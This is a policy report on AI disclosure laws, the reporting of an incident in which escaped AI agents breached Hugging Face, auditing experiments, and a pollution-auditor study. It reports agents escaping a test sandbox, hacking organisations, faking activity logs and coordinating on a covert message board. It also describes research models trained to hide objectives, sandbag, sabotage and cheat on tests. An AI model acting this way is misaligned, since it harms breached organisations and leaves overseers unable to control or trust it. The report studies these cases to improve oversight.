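So far, only the WhatsApp order has given people access to rival AI assistants, and it restored access they had a few months earlier. It is better evidence of how fast a regulator can reopen an existing interface than of whether chatbots on WhatsApp will make the market more competitive. Meta has appealed, and the order could still be overturned.

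The failure of Google's first European dataset is the most useful evidence. Between March 2024 and July 2026, Google was legally required to share data but could decide how, and it found only one buyer, for a small sample. Whether the data was worth having depended on the rules for anonymisation, price, age and eligibility. Microsoft's case was similar, since documentation due in nine months took more than eight years to satisfy the plaintiffs. A disclosure law that leaves the details to the company will therefore probably achieve very little, at least where rivals would use the disclosed information.

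It will not be clear until about 2028 whether well-specified sharing works. The number of companies that pass the audit and renew their licences will give an early hint. A rise in rivals' market share will be harder to interpret, because chatbots were already drawing people away from traditional search before anyone shared data. Researchers could separate the effect of data sharing from that of chatbots by checking whether a search engine that operates in many countries improves its answers to rare queries faster in Polish or Czech, which the European dataset covers well, than in languages it hardly covers.

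Even if these orders clearly succeeded, they would settle only part of the choice between disclosure and separation, because none of them covers the supply of computing power, which is where Jayapal's proposal would split companies. A company can copy search data at almost no cost and give it to ten rivals at once, but a chip can't serve two developers at the same moment. A cloud company that has to share chips fairly gives up capacity every time it complies, so it has a stronger reason to cheat than Google has when it shares click records.

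## What AI companies have disclosed under transparency laws

Unlike the orders against Google and Meta, AI transparency laws also apply to developers that do not dominate a market. The European Union's AI Act and two California laws, SB 53 on catastrophic risk and AB 2013 on training data, are in force. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027.

### What the laws require

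| Law | What developers must disclose | To whom and when | Check and penalty | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training content; for the most capable models, also serious incidents | Documentation to the EU's AI Office on request; training summary to the public; incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" | The AI Office can demand documents and test models; fines up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | In force since August 2025 and enforceable since August 2026; formal information requests sent, no known fine |
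| California SB 53 | A safety framework, a report on each new model, critical safety incidents, and summaries of risks from internal use | Framework and model reports to the public; incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk; internal-use summaries to the state, normally every three months | No required audit; the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026; no known penalty |
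| California AB 2013 | A summary of the datasets used in training | The public, on the developer's website | No agency assigned; up to $2,500 per violation under a general law on unfair competition | In force since January 2026; no known penalty |
| New York RAISE Act | A safety framework and critical safety incidents | Framework to the public; incidents to the state within 72 hours | No required audit; up to $1 million for a first violation | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; registration has opened |
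| Illinois SB 315 | Safety disclosures similar to New York's | The public and the state | A yearly independent audit, from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

The European rules cover general-purpose models and add duties for the most capable ones, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. Most of the large American developers signed it in 2025, though Meta refused. The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the damage, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists a two-day deadline for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers should also report any patterns, including near misses, that they had noticed in monitoring and could connect to the incident.

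A recent amendment postponed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems but left the duties for general-purpose models unchanged, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes powers designed to escalate from requesting documents to testing a model and ordering changes. The enforcement unit had 36 people when these powers took effect, The Next Web reported. The public complaints tool doesn't cover the duties for general-purpose models, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), but companies that build on a model can complain about its developer, and insiders can report anonymously.

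SB 53 applies most of its duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn more than $500 million a year. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, review it yearly and update it within 30 days of a material change (National Law Review). Reports on new models must summarise risk assessments and their results and describe any outside involvement, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). But an analysis for the California Assembly found that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures, so developers only have to explain whether and how they manage the risk.

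*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), written with a group convened by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Developers know the most about their technology, so the law lets them design their own safeguards, makes them disclose the evidence, and leaves the government to check it. The checking is weak because the law requires no audit. The group itself wants California to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Some of its members have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the incident reports.

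The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The federal FRONTIER Act would require them nationally.

### What companies have published

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford researchers, is the best-known measure of what AI developers publish ("foundation model" means roughly the same as "general-purpose model"). The researchers check each company's public documents against 100 yes-or-no indicators and give the company a point for each one it satisfies. The indicators cover the data, labour and computing used to build a model, the model's properties and tests, and its use after release.

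| Edition | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 40 |

The December 2025 edition of the index scored 13 companies. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney got 14 each. Companies revealed least about their training data, their computing, and how people use their models. The average score fell from 58 partly because the researchers made the test harder by adding indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The index gives companies points for statements without checking that they are true. The scoring came before SB 53 took effect, so it provides only a baseline for judging the law.

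In Europe, the best evidence on compliance comes from the AI Office's first formal requests for information, sent on 29 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks about compliance. Another set, about safety and security, went to developers including some of the most advanced. The duty to publish summaries had begun a year earlier, but some of the companies may not be late, because models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

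Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A month later the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times.

The dispute concerns a document that OpenAI published in May to satisfy the law. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI committed to rating every new model from one to three in four categories, including cyberattacks and loss of control. It then published no such ratings for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, remained the foundation of its safety work. It had rated Astra under that policy and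 put it in the highest category for cyber risk. But the older policy does not cover loss of control, which had become the most prominent danger over the summer.

If the allegation is right, OpenAI disclosed its most alarming result but broke its own rule. Anyone could spot the problem by comparing two public documents, which is an advantage of SB 53's design. But such comparisons catch only missing statements, because nobody outside the company could tell whether a published rating was too low. Three violations would cost at most $3 million, or 0.6 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company the framework rules cover.

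The design also gives developers a reason to promise less. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," said Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project. In 2025, Lily Stelling and other risk specialists scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria, and none met more than 35 percent. A framework that scores this low can still satisfy SB 53. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found this year that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain red lines. SB 53 does not prevent such changes, though nobody has shown that it caused them, and competition is enough to explain them.

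### How the Hugging Face breach came to light

Agents that had escaped from OpenAI's hacking test broke into Hugging Face, which detected and stopped them. The public first learned of the breach on 16 July, when Hugging Face announced it without saying whose agents were responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI voluntarily disclosed that its models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

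California's law, SB 53, did not require a report of the breach. Jonathan Snow, an official at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. According to National Law Review, the definition covers loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, harm resulting from a catastrophic risk, and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls. Nobody was killed or injured in the breach.

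The clause on deception makes the case less clear than Snow's answer suggests. The law's exclusion applies to evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* nevertheless says the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Investigators later found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. A lawyer could argue that this was deception the exclusion doesn't cover. The state could answer that the deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

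The public would have learned nothing at the time even from a mandatory report, because these reports go to the state. The state might not have learned much either, since the statute (reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack) asks for the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. California will publish anonymised totals once a year from 2027, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

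Another reporting requirement in SB 53 might have helped earlier. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. OpenAI was using an unreleased model internally when the breach happened. The summaries are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI had sent one or whether it mentioned the danger.

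Disclosure worked better in Europe, at least at first. Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic both informed them before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic had found that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach under the Act but that developers may not have to report future ones. One likely difficulty is that the Act regulates models that companies place on the market. The Hugging Face breach involved a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as well as an unreleased one, and a breach by an unreleased model alone might fall outside the rules.

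The first investigation raises the same question. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies and that it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Lawyers disagree about how broadly the Act applies, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

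OpenAI's reporting of other incidents was uneven. Between May and July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used a German wiki for software developers as a message board. Four outside researchers traced 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents and published their findings. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when, so outsiders cannot judge whether it was prompt. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that in another case that month, involving the software service RubyGems, the Commission knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but the company had filed no formal report. The Act requires reports of "serious" incidents but does not make fully clear what counts as serious.

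The fullest public account of the Hugging Face breach came from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, after OpenAI gave them access. They described about 1,200 agents that had found a shared message board and 700 that joined the attack. As conditions of access, they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did but contains very little about what managers knew.

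State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits. Wiener has an interest in making this claim because he is running for Congress on his AI record. He is probably right that an auditor with a legal mandate could have refused OpenAI's conditions, but an annual audit could easily have missed a problem that developed within weeks.

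### Three fallacies about data disclosure

Training-data rules have many of the same weaknesses. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three mistaken assumptions behind those rules: that the information legislators require will serve their purpose, that companies will supply it accurately, and that publishing it will change what companies do.

Shen and colleagues call the first problem the specification gap. Suppose a novelist wants to know whether a developer trained its model on her book. AB 2013 requires the developer to state whether its datasets include copyrighted material, but for almost any large model the answer is yes. She needs to be able to ask about her book and get a yes or no, which they call membership access, and no law they examined requires this. Even that answer would depend on how the developer searched, because searching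 for exact wording misses translations and close paraphrases.

Food labelling, which inspired many proposals for AI transparency, is an example of the enforcement gap. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48 percent of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Regulators later stopped checking labels by random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. California's AB 2013 is weaker still, because it names no enforcement agency and sets no standard format. A private plaintiff would have to show a financial loss caused by the missing disclosure, which is harder than showing a loss from the copying of their work.

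Developers may also have good reason not to disclose their data sources. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated copies. A developer in a similar position would help plaintiffs by disclosing its sources accurately, while the penalty under AB 2013 is up to $2,500 per violation. Courts sometimes count a violation for each affected consumer, so the total could be much larger, but no court has yet decided how to count violations under AB 2013.

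Disclosure rules can produce accurate information without improving what companies do. After the United States required food companies to declare sesame as an allergen, some added it to products and listed it, because that was easier than keeping traces of it out. People with sesame allergies got accurate labels but had fewer things to eat. An AI developer could likewise list thousands of sources, or write "publicly available online content", without changing its training data. Customers who objected could not switch to a better alternative if every good model had trained on much the same web pages.

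These examples show that disclosure can fail, but not how often it fails for AI. Shen and colleagues wrote about training data disclosures, which are meant partly for ordinary consumers. Safety disclosures mostly go to specialists and officials, who can read a technical report and, in Europe, demand a better one. The specification gap is the problem that most clearly carries over to safety, since SB 53 exists partly to warn the state about uncontrolled AI and its definition left out the year's best-known case. For data rules, Shen and colleagues recommend one clear purpose per rule, a common format, a named agency with enough funding, and help for journalists, academics and nonprofits who can interpret what companies publish.

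Guha, Lawrence and colleagues raised some of these objections in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a 2024 law review essay published before any of the laws took effect. They assessed disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing on whether each was technically possible, whether an agency could run it, and whether it fitted the harm. They warned that disclosure rules might demand information that no one could collect and that agencies lacked the expertise to check what they received. They preferred measures that help the government learn about emerging risks, such as reports of adverse events. California adopted incident reporting in 2025, but its threshold was too high to cover the Hugging Face breach.

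The two Stanford papers and the transparency index share several authors, so their agreement counts for less than three independent findings would.

### Trade secrets and compelled speech

Companies in the United States have challenged compelled disclosure on two constitutional grounds. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without compensation, and a trade secret can be property. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make anyone speak, including companies.

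xAI used both arguments against AB 2013 in a suit it filed on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It claimed that the sources and sizes of its datasets were trade secrets that would lose their value once published, and that California was forcing it to speak. It also called the law too vague to follow. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case went on, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. That kind of ruling is provisional and does not settle whether the law is constitutional.

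Earlier court rulings suggest limits on what disclosure laws can require. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand, because it took the manufacturers' secret recipes. A detailed list of an AI model's training data is closer to such a recipe than the short summary AB 2013 requires. Courts are most likely to allow compelled speech when a company must state plain, uncontroversial facts about its product. In 2024 another appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation, because the reports would reveal their opinions on contested subjects.

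The amount of data that went into a model looks like plain fact, but a developer's judgement about whether its model could escape control is closer to opinion, so a company could cite the 2024 ruling to challenge a requirement to publish that judgement. California could reply that the judgement concerns product safety, not which speech to allow. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws asked officials to identify laws whose reporting requirements might violate the First Amendment.

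Legislators can reduce both risks by requiring companies to send sensitive information only to officials. SB 53 lets companies remove trade secrets from what they publish if they describe in general terms what they took out and why. It also exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records requests. These protections make the law easier to defend in court, but they prevent the Midas Project and everyone else outside government from checking the withheld information.

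### Evidence that disclosure changed conduct

The Hugging Face breach led to changes in OpenAI's conduct, though OpenAI is the only source for most of them. The company told CBS News (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*) that it had strengthened safeguards across its research systems, reviewed its models' activity more broadly, notified affected organisations and published its findings. OpenAI also disclosed that the review had found unexpected behaviour involving websites of two US government agencies.

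These disclosures cannot count as results of the transparency laws, because Hugging Face had already exposed the intrusion and OpenAI faced public anger, a congressional inquiry and a state investigation. At the end of September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed the company about cybersecurity incidents and risks. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) does not accuse OpenAI of breaking SB 53, and says only that the department is monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws.

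Publicity had a clearer effect on politics. OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, but in August the company asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to Chen's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026). KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported that in September the legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws urged developers to negotiate a shared pace of development that outsiders could verify. Newsom signed two more AI safety bills and ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents. A company that expects this reaction has more reason to prevent the next breach, but also more reason to keep quiet about it if the law allows.

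SB 53 and the EU's information requests have affected what companies write down. OpenAI produced a framework to meet SB 53's requirement, and more than 30 companies now have to explain their missing training summaries to the EU. No study has yet tested whether disclosure requirements have led a developer to run longer safety tests, delay a model or change its training data.

California's first yearly summary of incident reports, due in 2027, will not settle the matter, because a total of zero could mean a safe year, companies failing to report, or more breaches like the one at Hugging Face.

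## Experiments on what auditors find and report

Researchers running an experiment can know what should have been reported, unlike the officials who will count California's incident reports. Some have planted faults in AI models to learn how much access an auditor needs to find them. In India, economists studied auditors' honesty by sending a second team to repeat the auditors' measurements.

### Levels of access

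*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only put questions to a model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) and train the model further. Outside-the-box access covers company material such as source code, training data, deployment details and internal test results, which an auditor with full white-box access may never see.

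Casper and colleagues argue that auditors miss too much if they can only question a model. A model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the question. The difference matters because a business customer might get the same model without the filter. A company that knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

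*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least black-box access. It reasons that answers from the actual system are concrete evidence about it, and that black-box access works regardless of the system's design and carries less risk than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper's position, since the minimum for every audit can still be too little for the most dangerous models. Experiments can measure how much auditors miss without deeper access.

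### The hidden-objective study

The best-known experiment is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, published in 2025 by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. Developers train chatbots partly with a reward model, a program that scores answers as a human rater might, and these programs have biases. The researchers wrote invented documents describing 52 such biases, including higher scores for answers that recommend films or use needless decimal places, and trained a model on the documents. They then trained it to exploit the biases and conceal that it was doing so.

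*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment in which four teams investigated a model without knowing what researchers had planted in it. Three teams could inspect the model's weights and search its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it.

The failure fits Casper's argument, but it is one team's result, and that team may have been less skilled or less lucky. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so their success doesn't show which of the two an auditor needs.

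In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3, whose weights Meta publishes. Automated questioning almost never made the rebuilt model reveal its objective, even when the questioner already knew it. Two indirect ways of questioning had drawn hints from Anthropic's original in 1.2 and 11.4 percent of attempts, but both failed on the rebuilt model. The model's internal activity was more informative. One pattern appeared whenever the model exploited a bias, and also when it read the invented documents. But the pattern also appeared on chemistry and other technical text, and the team did not test whether it would have led an auditor to the objective.

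### Larger tests with AI auditors

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Recruiting enough experts for a statistically meaningful result is also nearly impossible, according to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025. Anthropic therefore had AI agents replay the hidden-objective game. A single agent solved it only 13 percent of the time and tended to stick to an early guess. When many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings, the rate rose to 42 percent. Tools for reading the model's internals and for searching its training data were both key to winning. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

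AuditBench, from February 2026, is much larger. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a quiet preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and uniformly positive feedback for Anthropic's researchers. They trained four models for each behaviour, each in a different way, and taught all 56 not to confess. An AI investigator then examined every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, which makes almost 900 investigations per set. It made ten guesses at the planted behaviour in each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

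| What the investigator could do besides chat | Access needed | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | Queries | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue many varied pieces of raw text | Queries | 58.0% |
| Have the model write the user's side of many conversations | Queries | 53.2% |
| Choose the first words of many of the model's answers | Queries | 51.6% |
| Read summaries from a general-purpose automated auditor | Queries | 30.9% |
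| Adjust the model's internals to make it more honest | Internals | 22.3% |

In the three best methods, a second AI model wrote the varied prompts. When the investigator had to write them itself, the same methods did no better than ordinary chat.

With the second of these methods, queries can uncover a behaviour that appears only for certain users. An auditor who never claims to work at Anthropic, for example, will not see a model treat Anthropic's researchers differently. When the investigator had one such model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked there. The investigator followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts. None of the tools for reading the model's internals helped identify it.

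Those tools raised average success from 40 to 47 percent on the easiest models, but made the investigator slightly worse on models with the strongest training in concealment. The hardest group of models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received the same concealment training. On that group the average success rate was 22 percent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

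AuditBench conflicts less with Casper's argument and Anthropic's earlier result than it seems to. None of its 13 sets of tools included a search of the training data, so it compares querying a model with examining its internals and doesn't test the value of company records. The investigator also often misused good evidence. In one case, a tool pointed to competitive programming problems, a relevant clue because the model cheated on programming tests, but the investigator kept asking generic coding questions. A more skilled auditor might get more from the same access.

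A customer can't do the successful kind of querying through a chat window. The auditor has to be able to set the first words of an answer or remove the conversation format, and a developer can disable both options. A law that promised auditors only "query access" could leave them with the 35.5 percent method.

### False alarms and open sabotage

An investigator allowed ten guesses is not penalized for nine wrong ones. But a real auditor who wrongly accuses a company could do serious damage, particularly under the FRONTIER Act, where a verifier's warning could lead the government to suspend a model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) counted false alarms. Sandbagging means performing below one's ability on a test, which would let a dangerous model pass as harmless. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced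 models, and from FAR.AI and Anthropic.

One team prepared five models, two that were sandbagging and three honest ones with odd but harmless habits. Auditors spent 160 person-hours questioning the models and examining their internals. They classified one of the five correctly and flagged all three honest models as sandbagging. In a second phase of 80 hours, they could also train the models and classified two correctly, compared with the two or three expected from tossing a coin.

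Further training was still the most useful form of access. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer of the relevant kind restored its full ability every time. But the training sometimes improved honest models too, so it is better for measuring what a model can do than for proving that it had been hiding something. The game had one team of auditors and few models, so it cannot give a reliable error rate. The people who built the models were also trying to fool the auditors, which makes the game closer to auditing a dishonest developer than to finding an accidental fault.

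Auditors did much better against models that made no effort to hide. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor who reviewed the results identified all five models correctly within the two hours allowed. The automated auditor alone caught only one saboteur. Its notes on individual conversations almost always recorded the sabotage, but its overall reports and average scores lost that evidence among thousands of other conversations.

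The human auditor was Samuel Bowman, who co-wrote the study and plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits. The result is therefore good evidence that the company's own procedure can catch an obvious saboteur when an expert reads the worst conversations, but it doesn't show how well an outsider with less access would have done.

*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that what an automated auditor draws out of a model can also depend on the context the auditor receives. The realism of the test scenarios, which the study scored separately, varied too. In one pairing of auditor and model, the average realism score was 7.8 when the auditor had no extra material and 7.4 when it had a real codebase. Two companies could therefore use the same tool and get results that readers cannot compare, unless their reports state what material the auditor had. Models also increasingly recognise tests,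 which weakens the results as evidence. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a report by the think tank IAPS. In December 2026 the institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

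An auditor can also find a fault and leave it out of the report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories likely to pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly audit since 1996.

Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for a false report. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while taking the measurements properly at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

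The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 factories. For 233 of them, chosen at random, the researchers and the state regulator changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges, unannounced, to repeat 20 percent of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
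- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy, so the least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

The old system continued at the other 240 factories, where the engineers also repeated a sample of readings near the end. The auditors had reported that 7 percent of readings for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, were over the legal limit, but the engineers found 59 percent. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a factory within the limit.

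The new terms cut such false reports by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported readings within the limit 18 percentage points less often at the factories with the new terms. This is the study's most persuasive finding, because it means that the terms of employment changed what the same firms reported. Some false reporting continued under the new system. For particulate matter, 39 percent of the auditors' readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14 percent of the engineers'.

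About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories audited under the new terms. The reduction came mostly from water pollution and from the dirtiest factories. Capping the most extreme one percent of readings shrinks it by nearly half. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

The regulator's enforcement practices explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found a reading below 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the factory's power in under 10 percent of cases. When the reading was above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70 percent. Accurate reports therefore changed the behaviour of the factories most likely to face these penalties.

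The experiment made all four changes at once, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but every auditor in the reformed group got it at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support one another, because without re-checks an auditor can take the higher pay without reporting accurately, and without random assignment a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with re-checks. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300.

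### How AI companies' auditors are chosen and paid

Outside evaluators of frontier models mostly work by agreement with the developer, which decides whom to admit and on what terms. An evaluator who writes a harsh report may not be asked back, which creates pressure even when the developer isn't paying. METR says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, but it still needs their permission to see unreleased models and internal records. After the Hugging Face breach, METR and Redwood Research got 18 days of OpenAI's records and had to leave the company's safeguards out of their assessment. With the same power, a Gujarat factory could have chosen which weeks the auditor measured and which chimneys were off limits.

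Public funding removes one source of pressure on auditors. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes how the institute independently tests leading systems before and after release, then works with the companies to strengthen safeguards based on the findings. The institute also publishes some of its methods, for example in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026). Taxpayers pay for this work, so it meets the Gujarat experiment's condition of central payment. But the institute depends on developers' cooperation to test models before release, which gives it some reason to be tactful about current models in order to keep its access to future ones.

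The licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would have much stronger access rights. But a developer would choose its own verifier from the licensed ones and presumably pay it, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Supporters such as Fathom expect competition between verifiers to improve their methods, but competition between Gujarat's auditors drove the price of an audit below the cost of doing one. AI verifiers might behave better, since there would be few of them and each would have a reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors have better incentives in a concentrated market, but add that recent American experience suggests even very concentrated markets need oversight.

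Congress could correct much of this without changing what verifiers are allowed to see. The government could assign verifiers to developers and pay them from a levy on the industry, and a second verifier could repeat part of the work. Randomly reassigning verifiers every year would probably be a mistake, because a verifier needs time to learn how a laboratory works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for the same reason where an auditor has to learn a client's books.

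### How far the results carry over

A planted fault may be easier or harder to find than a real one. In AuditBench the researchers deliberately trained each behaviour into the models, and such narrow training leaves traces that may make a model easier to audit than one whose bad habits developed gradually. But they also trained the models to conceal, which an honest developer would not do. The success rates of 58 and 22 percent are therefore a poor guide to how often an audit of a commercial model would catch a serious problem. The comparisons between methods are more useful. So far they give the best support to varied querying with few restrictions, followed by the right to train the model. It is still unclear how much an auditor gains from reading the model's internals.

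The largest gap in this evidence concerns company records. None of these experiments gave auditors a developer's internal messages, incident logs or list of models in use and measured what they found. The dispute over OpenAI's breach and the missing protocols in the Microsoft case both largely concerned such records. A researcher could remove some incidents from a realistic set of logs and test whether auditors find the omissions.

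The Gujarat result depends on a second person being able to take the same reading and get roughly the same number. Parts of an AI audit can be checked this way. For example, another auditor can rerun a test of whether a model gives dangerous instructions. But the FRONTIER Act would require a verifier to judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and nobody can re-measure that. A dishonest verifier could report every test accurately and still bias that judgment.

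Gujarat had hundreds of factories and dozens of audit firms, so re-checking a fifth of the readings produced enough data to grade each firm. But if there were five very large AI developers, each with two verifier's reports a year, re-checking a fifth of the reports would cover only two a year, and a single false report would have an 80 percent chance of going undetected. Repeating a fifth of the tests in every report would work better. If a report contains 50 test results and five are false, repeating ten at random will catch at least one false result about 69 percent of the time.

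Re-checks would particularly suit the matched requests that Besanson and Celani propose for detecting foreclosure, although nobody has tried the Gujarat design for this purpose. A second auditor could repeat the requests a few days later and compare the two sets of delays. The company could avoid detection by slowing rivals down only between visits, so the visits would have to be unannounced, as they were in Gujarat, and the requests would have to look like an ordinary customer's.

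## Technical ways to check that a disclosure is true

The engineers who re-checked Gujarat's factories could put a second probe into the same chimney. Much of what an AI company discloses can't be measured again so easily, because the training run ended months ago or the computing happens in a building that outsiders aren't allowed to enter. Cryptographers and hardware engineers have developed ways to check such claims without repeating all the work or seeing all the company's secrets, and which method helps depends on the claim.

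| Claim | Ways to check it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Customers get the model the company names | A fingerprint of the weights, plus a cryptographic proof or hardware attestation for sampled replies | Replies outside the sample |
| The developer trained the model on the listed data | Re-running random parts of a fingerprinted training record | Work missing from the record |
| The developer used no more computing than it declared | Adding up all checked work and comparing it with the chips' capacity | Chips the inspector doesn't know about |
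| A safety test gave the published result | Running the test inside sealed hardware | Whether customers use the same model |
| Rivals get the same service as the company's own products | Matched requests through both channels | The reason for any difference |

### Fingerprints published in advance

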